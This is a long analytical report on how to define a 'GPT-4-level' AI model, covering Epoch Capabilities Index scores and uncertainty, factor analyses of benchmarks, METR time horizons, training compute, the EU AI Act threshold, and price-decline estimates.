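If two models' estimates each have a standard error of s, their 90% intervals extend 1.645s on either side and stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.29s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference of 1.645 × √2 × s, or about 2.33s, is enough to pass a 90% test. Requiring separate intervals therefore means requiring a gap about 40% larger than the 90% test does.

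Overlap is also poor evidence of equality, because wide intervals can overlap even when the estimates are far apart. Llama 2-70B's interval reaches 117.5 and the June GPT-4's starts at 116.0, but their estimates differ by more than eight points. If overlap counted as a match, a model would match GPT-4 more easily the less certain its estimate was.

A better approach is to estimate the probability that the new model is at least as capable as the reference version. A rough version needs only the published intervals. Dividing the width of a 90% interval by 3.29 gives an approximate standard error, which is 2.8 points for the March GPT-4 and 1.9 for Llama 3.1-405B. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.8² + 1.9²), or 3.4. Llama's lead of 2.8 points is about 0.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. The same calculation for the other models in the March column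 gives these results:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Rough probability that it was at least as capable as the March 2023 GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 121.2 | 114.4 to 123.5 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 124.6 | 119.0 to 127.1 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 | Over 99% |

DeepSeek-V2 was probably weaker than GPT-4, although its interval includes GPT-4's estimate. DeepSeek-V3 was very probably stronger than GPT-4, although their intervals overlap. The probability that Llama 2-70B was stronger than the June GPT-4 is about 3%.

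These percentages assume that the two models' errors are normally distributed and independent, and neither assumption is quite true. GPT-4's interval extends 5.4 points below its estimate but only 3.9 above, and both models' scores depend on the same anchors and benchmark difficulties. If the estimated difficulty of an old benchmark changes, the scores of all models tested on it may shift in the same direction, so the difference between two models can be more certain than their separate intervals imply.

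With Epoch's Bayesian method, the probability of a match can be calculated directly, without assuming independence. The method's main fit produces 4,000 sets of plausible values, each with a capability for every model. If the new model is at least as capable as GPT-4 in 3,200 of them, the probability of a match is 80%. A matching rule could require a probability of 50% or 95%, for example. Under the rough figures above, a 50% rule gives July 2024 for the March version, and a 95% rule gives December 2024.

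### How much do the scores change?

A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests the model. The program fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and, through it, other models' ECIs. Epoch AI warns of these shifts and says it may also revisit the two anchors.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
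| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.3 | 129.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8 | 141.1 |
| Muse Spark | 154.6 | 152.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 |

GPT-5 nano's earlier score comes from an edition in which Epoch AI listed different reasoning settings separately, which may explain part of its rise. Fable 5.1 scored 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in October in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-4's score changed by 0.4 points, which is much smaller than its interval but larger than the 0.3-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

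The intervals can also shift when the scores barely change. In a table that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an interval of 127.0 to 133.3. By September, its score had risen by 0.1, but its interval had shifted down to 125.0 to 131.2. The mid-2026 table also gave GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, even though GPT-5 was an anchor. The September table gave GPT-5 no interval. A matching rule that uses the ends of intervals can therefore produce a different result because the method changed.

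As with Arena ratings, it is safest to compare two scores from the same edition.

### What does GPT-4's score rest on?

New editions can't add much direct evidence about the March 2023 version, because nobody can run it anymore. Its score depends on results published while it was available, and on how later models' results change the estimated difficulty of those tests.

To cover older models, Epoch AI added older benchmarks and took the scores from developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may report the tests on which their models look best. For newer models, it can reduce this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. Neither method can now fill the gaps in the March GPT-4's scores.

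Another problem is that developers report scores obtained under different protocols, as happened with Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU. The index can treat some of this variation as noise, but if a company consistently uses favourable protocols, the index will overestimate its models.

The width of the intervals reflects some of these weaknesses. The interval for the March version of GPT-4 is 9.3 points wide, while the one for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 3.3 points wide. But an interval only shows how much a score might vary given the data and the assumptions, so it doesn't account for the possibility that all of a developer's published results are too favourable.

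### How well does a single number fit the results?

The index grew out of research by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, funded by Google DeepMind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the same equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark had no score.

They used a simpler fitting method, which minimised the squared differences between actual and expected scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and their results stayed very similar when they varied this cutoff.

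Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of one benchmark, so their numbers look different. The March GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Rescaling these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 puts GPT-4 at about 125, close to its later score of 126.2. Claude 3 Opus, at about 127, and GPT-4o, at about 129, are also close to their later scores. GPT-4's position has therefore stayed about the same despite new data and a change of method, although its exact position relative to Claude 3 Opus has changed.

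They also checked how well the fitted numbers reproduce the benchmark scores, using R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the expected scores account for (1 is a perfect fit). The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple equation, but the program had already used these scores to estimate the capabilities, so predicting new scores would be a harder test.

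A comparison with a different kind of measurement is closer to an independent check. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with published time horizons to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

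This suggests that the index measures something beyond the specific questions in its benchmarks. But newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so two measures can agree closely across several years of models and still disagree about models released in the same month. Claims that a model has just matched GPT-4 usually depend on comparisons between models released close together.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicts, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model with the same overall score as GPT-4 may therefore still do worse than GPT-4 on a given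 task.

### GPT-4 and the current frontier

This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between current leading models and GPT-4. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index, just ahead of Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Mantell and Stewart put at 166. That score is 40 points above the March GPT-4's, a gap more than four times the width of GPT-4's interval.

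Since the units are arbitrary, Ho and colleagues suggest measuring such gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". One jump is 23.8 points in the September table, so a score of 166 is about 1.7 jumps above GPT-4. People who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 can get a sense of the distance from this, but they can't learn from it what a model at 166 can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that had since taken the lead and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

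## Is there one GPT-4 level, or several?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a single score of 126.2. A single score is a good summary only if models that do well at one kind of task also do well at the others. Otherwise GPT-4 has separate levels in mathematics, factual knowledge and long software tasks, and a rival model may reach those levels years apart.

### The case for one level

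Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a decent guide to its rank in another.

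Principal component analysis quantifies the pattern by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, would account for all the variation if one number determined all of a model's results, and for about a tenth if the scores came from ten unrelated benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in the index's data. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like a measure of general capability. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its data with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

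Other researchers have used different tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five benchmarks that developers often quote, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten standard benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models memory tests and other tasks based on psychological tests for people.

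| Analysis | Data | Share of variation in the first component or factor | Dimensions the data supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 tasks, 4,395 models | 72% | 5 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | Pooled benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% | 1, perhaps 2 |
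| *CogBattery* | Human-style cognitive tasks | 39% | 2 |

(Kearns's figure is a share of what the five factors explain together, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.)

The share is highest for the tests most like those in GPT-4's launch table and lowest for the least similar ones. One number therefore summarizes a model's performance well on standard benchmarks, but less well on unusual tasks.

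Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that part of the agreement reflects only the general improvement of models. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the agreement remained, though 19 models is a small sample.

### What a single number leaves out

Epoch AI also examined the second component, which was only slightly larger than random data would produce. This component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o had the lowest scores.

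Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one component dominates and that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them at the same time.

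In the deep world, a model that matches GPT-4 on benchmarks should also match it on a task that nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it may not, unless its developer worked on that kind of task. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for a model's size. In a conventional analysis, the dominant factor correlated moderately with the number of parameters (R² = 0.47). Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size as a variable and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. The three largest factors in that model explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominates. But the split was nearly the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when the model kept the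 S-shaped curve and left out size. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the assumed curve, and the number of "levels" in the data depends partly on which curve the analyst chooses.

Krakauer found signs that a second factor has grown since models began to reason at length. Among models released from September 2024, the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell to 64%. The second factor seemed to separate "depth of search", as in hard mathematics and science, from "breadth of recall", as in MMLU. This result comes from only four models.

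Krakauer also reports that, across 19 models, most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other once the general factor is removed. Much of this follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence of a trade-off between skills. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. That pushes the average correlation towards −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

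In August 2026, other researchers fitted four abilities instead of one and included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Apart from an allowance for guessing, their equation works like this:

expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b).

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is the benchmark's weight on that ability, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

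| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including software repair | About level with a skilled generalist |
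| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as the ARC science exam | Unknown, because the leading models have not taken these tests |

The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scored above all the human groups, which suggests that performance on that axis's benchmarks depends more on broad recall than on the ability to do research. The last axis is hard to use for comparing current leading models with GPT-4, because GPT-4 has published scores on such tests and the current models don't.

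The axes are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently on the agentic axis. Including people also adds to the need for extra axes, because people find many puzzles easy that models find hard. A comparison between GPT-4 and another language model may need fewer axes.

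### How a small model can pass GPT-4 in mathematics and trail it in facts

An invented model, Cedar, shows what several abilities would mean for the label. Suppose that mathematics tests give reasoning a weight of 0.9 and factual recall a weight of 0.1, while fact tests do the reverse. GPT-4 has an ability of 1 in both. Cedar, a small later model, has 2 in reasoning and 0 in recall. If every test has a difficulty of zero, the equation gives these scores:

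| | Mathematics test | Fact test | Average of three mathematics tests and one fact test | Average of one mathematics test and three fact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cedar | 86% | 55% | 78% | 63% |

Cedar is GPT-4-level in mathematics but not in factual recall. Whether it is GPT-4-level overall depends on how many tests of each kind the index contains.

Real scores show at least the first half of this pattern. GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored 95.0% on 100 GSM8K questions, while the original GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the full test, although a lead of that size could be due to chance. If Krakauer's split between search and recall is real, small models trained to reason at length are the most likely to show both halves.

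The ranking of two models can even reverse between easier and harder problems in the same subject. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems sorted into tiers. One Gemini 3 model appeared to solve about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while another appeared to solve about 60% and 5%, so neither is clearly better at mathematics.

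### Lewis's argument about distances

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the distances between models are much more problematic than their order. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also mean equal differences. Lewis claims that measures of AI capability are roughly ordinal, although people read graphs of them as if the scales were interval.

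The argument goes in two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from that to what people care about. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics. That conclusion needs only a loose connection at each step, but concluding that the first person is 50% better would need an almost exact one at both.

This also applies to statistical indices, because someone has to choose the curve that links capability to score. Take three models that score 50%, 73% and 95% on a benchmark. With the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the second gap in capability is about twice the first. With a straight line, the two gaps are almost equal. The models' order is the same either way. Ho and colleagues compared an S-shaped curve with a clipped straight line and found that they fit the data about equally well, with an R² of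 0.864 for one and 0.868 for the other.

Krakauer's scale and the Epoch index put Llama 2 70B Chat, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same order but space them differently. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 100 for o1-preview, with GPT-4 at 58 and GPT-4o at 86. The step from Llama 2 to GPT-4 is about twice the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o on that scale, and roughly four or more times as large on the Epoch index.

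Similarly, on Ho and colleagues' index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users felt that the later jump was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had hidden the progress, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances come from the assumptions of the model behind the index, so they shouldn't be expected to match people's impressions.

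Lewis also objects that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of newer models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and suggests that this change may explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Progress may really have sped up, and very easy or very hard benchmarks may have flatter slopes because most models score near the top or bottom.

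### Does "GPT-4-level" need distances?

Most uses of the label survive this argument, because they need only an order. Let C be capability on some index and f any function that always increases, so that f stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Then

C(M) ≥ C(V) exactly when f(C(M)) ≥ f(C(V)).

Stretching the index's scale doesn't change whether a new model meets a rule that requires it to be at least as capable as GPT-4, or to have a 95% probability of being so. It also doesn't change the date on which a model first passed GPT-4 or the number of months between two models' passing it, because those are measured on the calendar. But it can change whether a model is "within two index points of GPT-4" or "1.7 GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps above GPT-4".

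*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* reaches a compatible conclusion. It accepts using benchmarks to rank models loosely and to check milestones, such as whether a model can do a certain thing yet, but not to measure how fast capability is growing.

Because models have several abilities, their ranking on an index can depend on which tests it includes. Adding hard coding benchmarks raises models that are good at coding, and can change whether a model like Cedar ranks above or below GPT-4. A model that beats GPT-4 at every ability stays ahead however the tests are weighted. The mix of tests therefore matters most for models close to GPT-4 and for models with uneven skills.

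Readers' replies to Lewis's essay mostly concerned what to do about the problem it describes. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another said that even temperature is less simple than Lewis implies, because different kinds of thermometer agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Scientists deal with this by building models that predict specific outcomes, and this reader recommended asking equally specific questions about AI, such as whether a system can solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

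A third reply came from the organiser of a planned quarterly assessment, in which a panel will estimate how close AI is to a defined threshold. The published number will be a probability, so it needs no unit of capability. The organiser conceded that the definition of the threshold may not capture what people care about, a weakness it shares with "GPT-4-level".

### What does a time horizon of 3.5 minutes mean?

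METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, measures capability by how long tasks take skilled people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, of January 2026, put GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9. GPT-4 should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, though it can also fail at shorter ones. The figure does not measure how long GPT-4 itself works. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, so the figure may not apply to other fields, such as legal work.

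METR records how long people take on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. GPT-4 would then complete 67% of tasks that take a person 1.75 minutes, 50% at 3.5 minutes, 33% at 7 minutes and 20% at 14 minutes.

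The upper end of GPT-4's interval is more than four times the lower end, or about two doublings. Lewis estimates that each doubling corresponds to an increase of only about six percentage points in the score on METR's tasks, so the interval spans about 13 points.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats minutes as a natural unit. Lewis accepts that they measure time but doubts that they are proportional to capability. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the whole increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks that doublings are closer to how people judge ability, and that on such a scale the time horizon and the Epoch index show much the same pattern.

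The number of minutes also depends on whose work is timed. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its software engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it recruited. If every task took people a tenth of the time, GPT-4's horizon would be 21 seconds. Every other model's horizon would shrink by the same factor, so the models' ranking would not change.

One of Lewis's examples does affect the order. Editing the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore improve on easy tasks, do no worse on hard ones, and still get a lower rating. When a model's horizon closely matches GPT-4's, it is worth also comparing the share of tasks each model completed.

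### How well do people know what GPT-4 could do?

People who call a model GPT-4-level in conversation usually rely on their memory of using GPT-4. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game that tests such knowledge. It shows players a question and asks for the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answered it correctly. Nicholas Carlini made the game because many people spoke confidently about what language models could never do, apparently without knowing what current ones could do.

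The game scores players by log-loss, where lower is better. If p is the probability a player gives that GPT-4 was right, the score is −ln(p) if it was right and −ln(1 − p) if it was wrong. A player who always says 50% scores 0.693. A forecast of 90% scores 0.105 if GPT-4 was right but 2.303 if it was wrong, so a player who is 90% sure every time must be right on at least 74% of the questions to beat 0.693.

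At the end, the game rates how well players' confidence matched their accuracy. It rated one player "highly over-confident" and another "wildly over-confident". Both would have scored better with the same guesses and less certainty. Two players are too few to show how well people in general knew GPT-4, and those who chose to play may not be typical.

The game also tests narrower knowledge than someone needs to call a model "GPT-4-level". Players predict how GPT-4 responded to particular prompts, and a player could do this badly but still have a sound idea of whether GPT-4 was better than another model. But someone who can't predict which questions GPT-4 would get right has a weak basis for saying, from memory, that a new model is just as good.

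## Why do estimates of the compute, price and size of GPT-4-level models disagree?

People also describe GPT-4's level by a model's training compute, the price of using it and its size. Anyone who reports the price or size of "GPT-4-level models" must first decide which models are GPT-4-level, usually with a test, so these two figures are less objective than they look beside benchmark scores. Training compute seems to avoid this problem.

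### Can training compute replace a test?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Someone who knows a model's design can approximate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. If a developer keeps the design secret, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the training run.

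Training compute is an appealing way to define "GPT-4-level" because, unlike a benchmark score, it can't be contaminated or saturated, and a developer can plan it before training starts. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's training compute, a limit on compute would have been much easier to follow than the open letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

Epoch AI estimates from training hardware and training time that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and labels the figure "low-precision". In June 2025, it counted 33 models as trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes these as over 30 models "trained at the scale of GPT-4", but the cut-off is about half of the estimate for GPT-4. Nine of the 33 have estimates below GPT-4's, and eight have no numerical estimate. Only GPT-4 and 15 others have estimates at least as high as GPT-4's. Three of the 33 (OpenAI's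 Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video and could not take a text exam such as MMLU.

When a developer disclosed too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute and read off the compute that matched the new model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Such an estimate isn't independent evidence that a model is GPT-4-level, because it is based on the model's benchmark scores and adds another source of error.

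### Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

The figures below come from a table that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026, so the ECI scores differ slightly from the September edition's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | | 126.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | the same | 121.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 37% | 129.4 |
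| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 18 times | 137.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 137.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 28% | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points above GPT-4 with less than a sixth of its compute. The updated DeepSeek-V3 came within half a point of GPT-4.5, which used more than 100 times as much compute. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks, but this is unlikely to explain differences this large.

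Training compute is an incomplete measure of capability. Training methods improve, so later developers get more from each operation. Many also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's total excludes the compute used for the larger one. Reasoning models can also improve their answers by using more compute when they respond, after training is over. Finally, the March and June versions of GPT-4 can't be distinguished by their training compute.

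Estimates also change over time. In its June 2025 count, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the later figure.

Compute is still useful for finding models worth testing. Among models trained with similar methods at about the same time, more compute usually brings higher scores, which is why Epoch AI could estimate one from the other.

### The European Union's threshold

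The European Union's AI Act uses compute in roughly this way. Epoch AI describes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a way to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Crossing the threshold creates a legal presumption about a model but doesn't show that it matches GPT-4. A model below the threshold isn't necessarily weaker or safer. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, is well below the threshold but scores 22 points above GPT-4 on the ECI.

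Outsiders may also be unable to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. But Epoch AI listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because Inflection-2 had used that much and Inflection-2.5 beat it on a range of benchmarks.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models as training budgets grow, so Epoch AI warns that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. But better training methods now let developers build models of GPT-4's capability with less compute, so a regulator who wanted to keep covering such models would have to lower the threshold.

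### How is a price trend at GPT-4's level calculated?

Companies usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. A model's own price may hardly change, but new models can offer the same capability for less. Epoch AI measures this in three steps:

1. It chooses a benchmark and a score, such as the 33% that it assigns to GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions.
2. It goes through the models that reach that score in order of release and keeps each one that is cheaper than all those before it.
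3. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time, and converts the slope to a yearly rate.

The price is an average that counts the input price three times as heavily as the output price. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its average price is (3 × 30 + 60)/4, or $37.50 per million tokens.

At GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the series is as follows:

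| Cheapest model at the time | Date | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

Epoch AI reports that this price fell by a factor of 40 a year, but it did not fall steadily. It fell almost 300-fold in the first 14 months, then from 13 cents to 12 in the next seven. Using only the first and last prices would give a factor of about 26 a year.

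The reference score is also an assumption. Epoch AI used the June 2023 version's score because the two versions had performed similarly on many other tests.

The rate for the same model varies by benchmark. The rates below, except the one for GPQA Diamond, are calculated from the prices on Epoch AI's fitted lines.

| Yardstick | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to reach it | Its price | Yearly fall |
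|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1-8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 37-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 40-fold |
| MATH Level 5 (June 2023 GPT-4) | 23% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 73-fold |
| Arena rating | 1186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 76-fold |

In the HumanEval row, models can qualify as GPT-4-level on weak evidence. Llama 3.1-8B qualifies, although it scores more than ten points below GPT-4 on the ECI. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo also qualifies, with 71%, although GPT-3.5 was far behind GPT-4 in OpenAI's launch results. GPT-4's 67% is its launch score, so the two scores probably come from different protocols. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo qualifies, the price of "GPT-4-level" programming drops from $37.50 to $3.25 within three months of GPT-4's release.

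Across all benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. When it excluded models released before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. Some of the fastest rates are based on short periods. One of the steepest declines, in the price of matching the first GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the yearly rate extrapolates that pace to a full year.

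### Tokens, whole tasks and the whole market

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because a later model may use more tokens. Suppose GPT-4 uses 1,000 tokens for a task at $37.50 per million, and a later reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens at $1 per million. The price per token falls 37.5-fold, but the cost of the task falls only from 3.75 cents to 2 cents.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price trends for this reason. For the remaining models, it checked six trends and found that the cost of running the benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the trend where the two differed most, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold.

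METR (2026) defines a measure that accounts for the number of tokens. A model's "expenditure at fixed score" is the smallest amount, in dollars, that a tester must spend for the model to reach a target score. The measure is undefined for a model that can't reach the target at any level of spending.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running models at a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, far less than Epoch AI's median. They also cite a study in which the expected cost of getting one correct answer, called "cost-of-pass", fell 24.5-fold a year on the benchmark MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The estimated decline therefore depends on the benchmark even when the price covers the whole answer.

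Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses prices from across the market instead of only the cheapest. The method, a hedonic price index, estimates how price depends on capability and on the month:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ.

Here β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and δₜ is the effect of month t. If δₜ falls by 0.1 from one month to the next, the price of a model with the same capability falls by about 10%.

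Zhu's main estimate is that prices fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. In natural logarithms, the fall is 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. An index that followed each model's own price would have recorded a drop of only 7%, because most of the change came when new models entered the market.

Part of the gap between the 1.7-fold and 50-fold estimates exists because they cover different periods. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's data end in early 2025, and the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had almost stopped falling by May 2024.

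The rest of the difference is harder to attribute to the period. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted OECD index of AI prices that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year, over almost the same months as Epoch AI's series for GPT-4. The OECD index covers more than text models. It also averages across the market, whereas each Epoch AI series starts when a model sets a new record on the benchmark and has no rival at that level, then tracks the cheapest model that reaches that level. Epoch AI's series therefore measure the price decline for a buyer who needs only that score and will switch to any model that reaches it.

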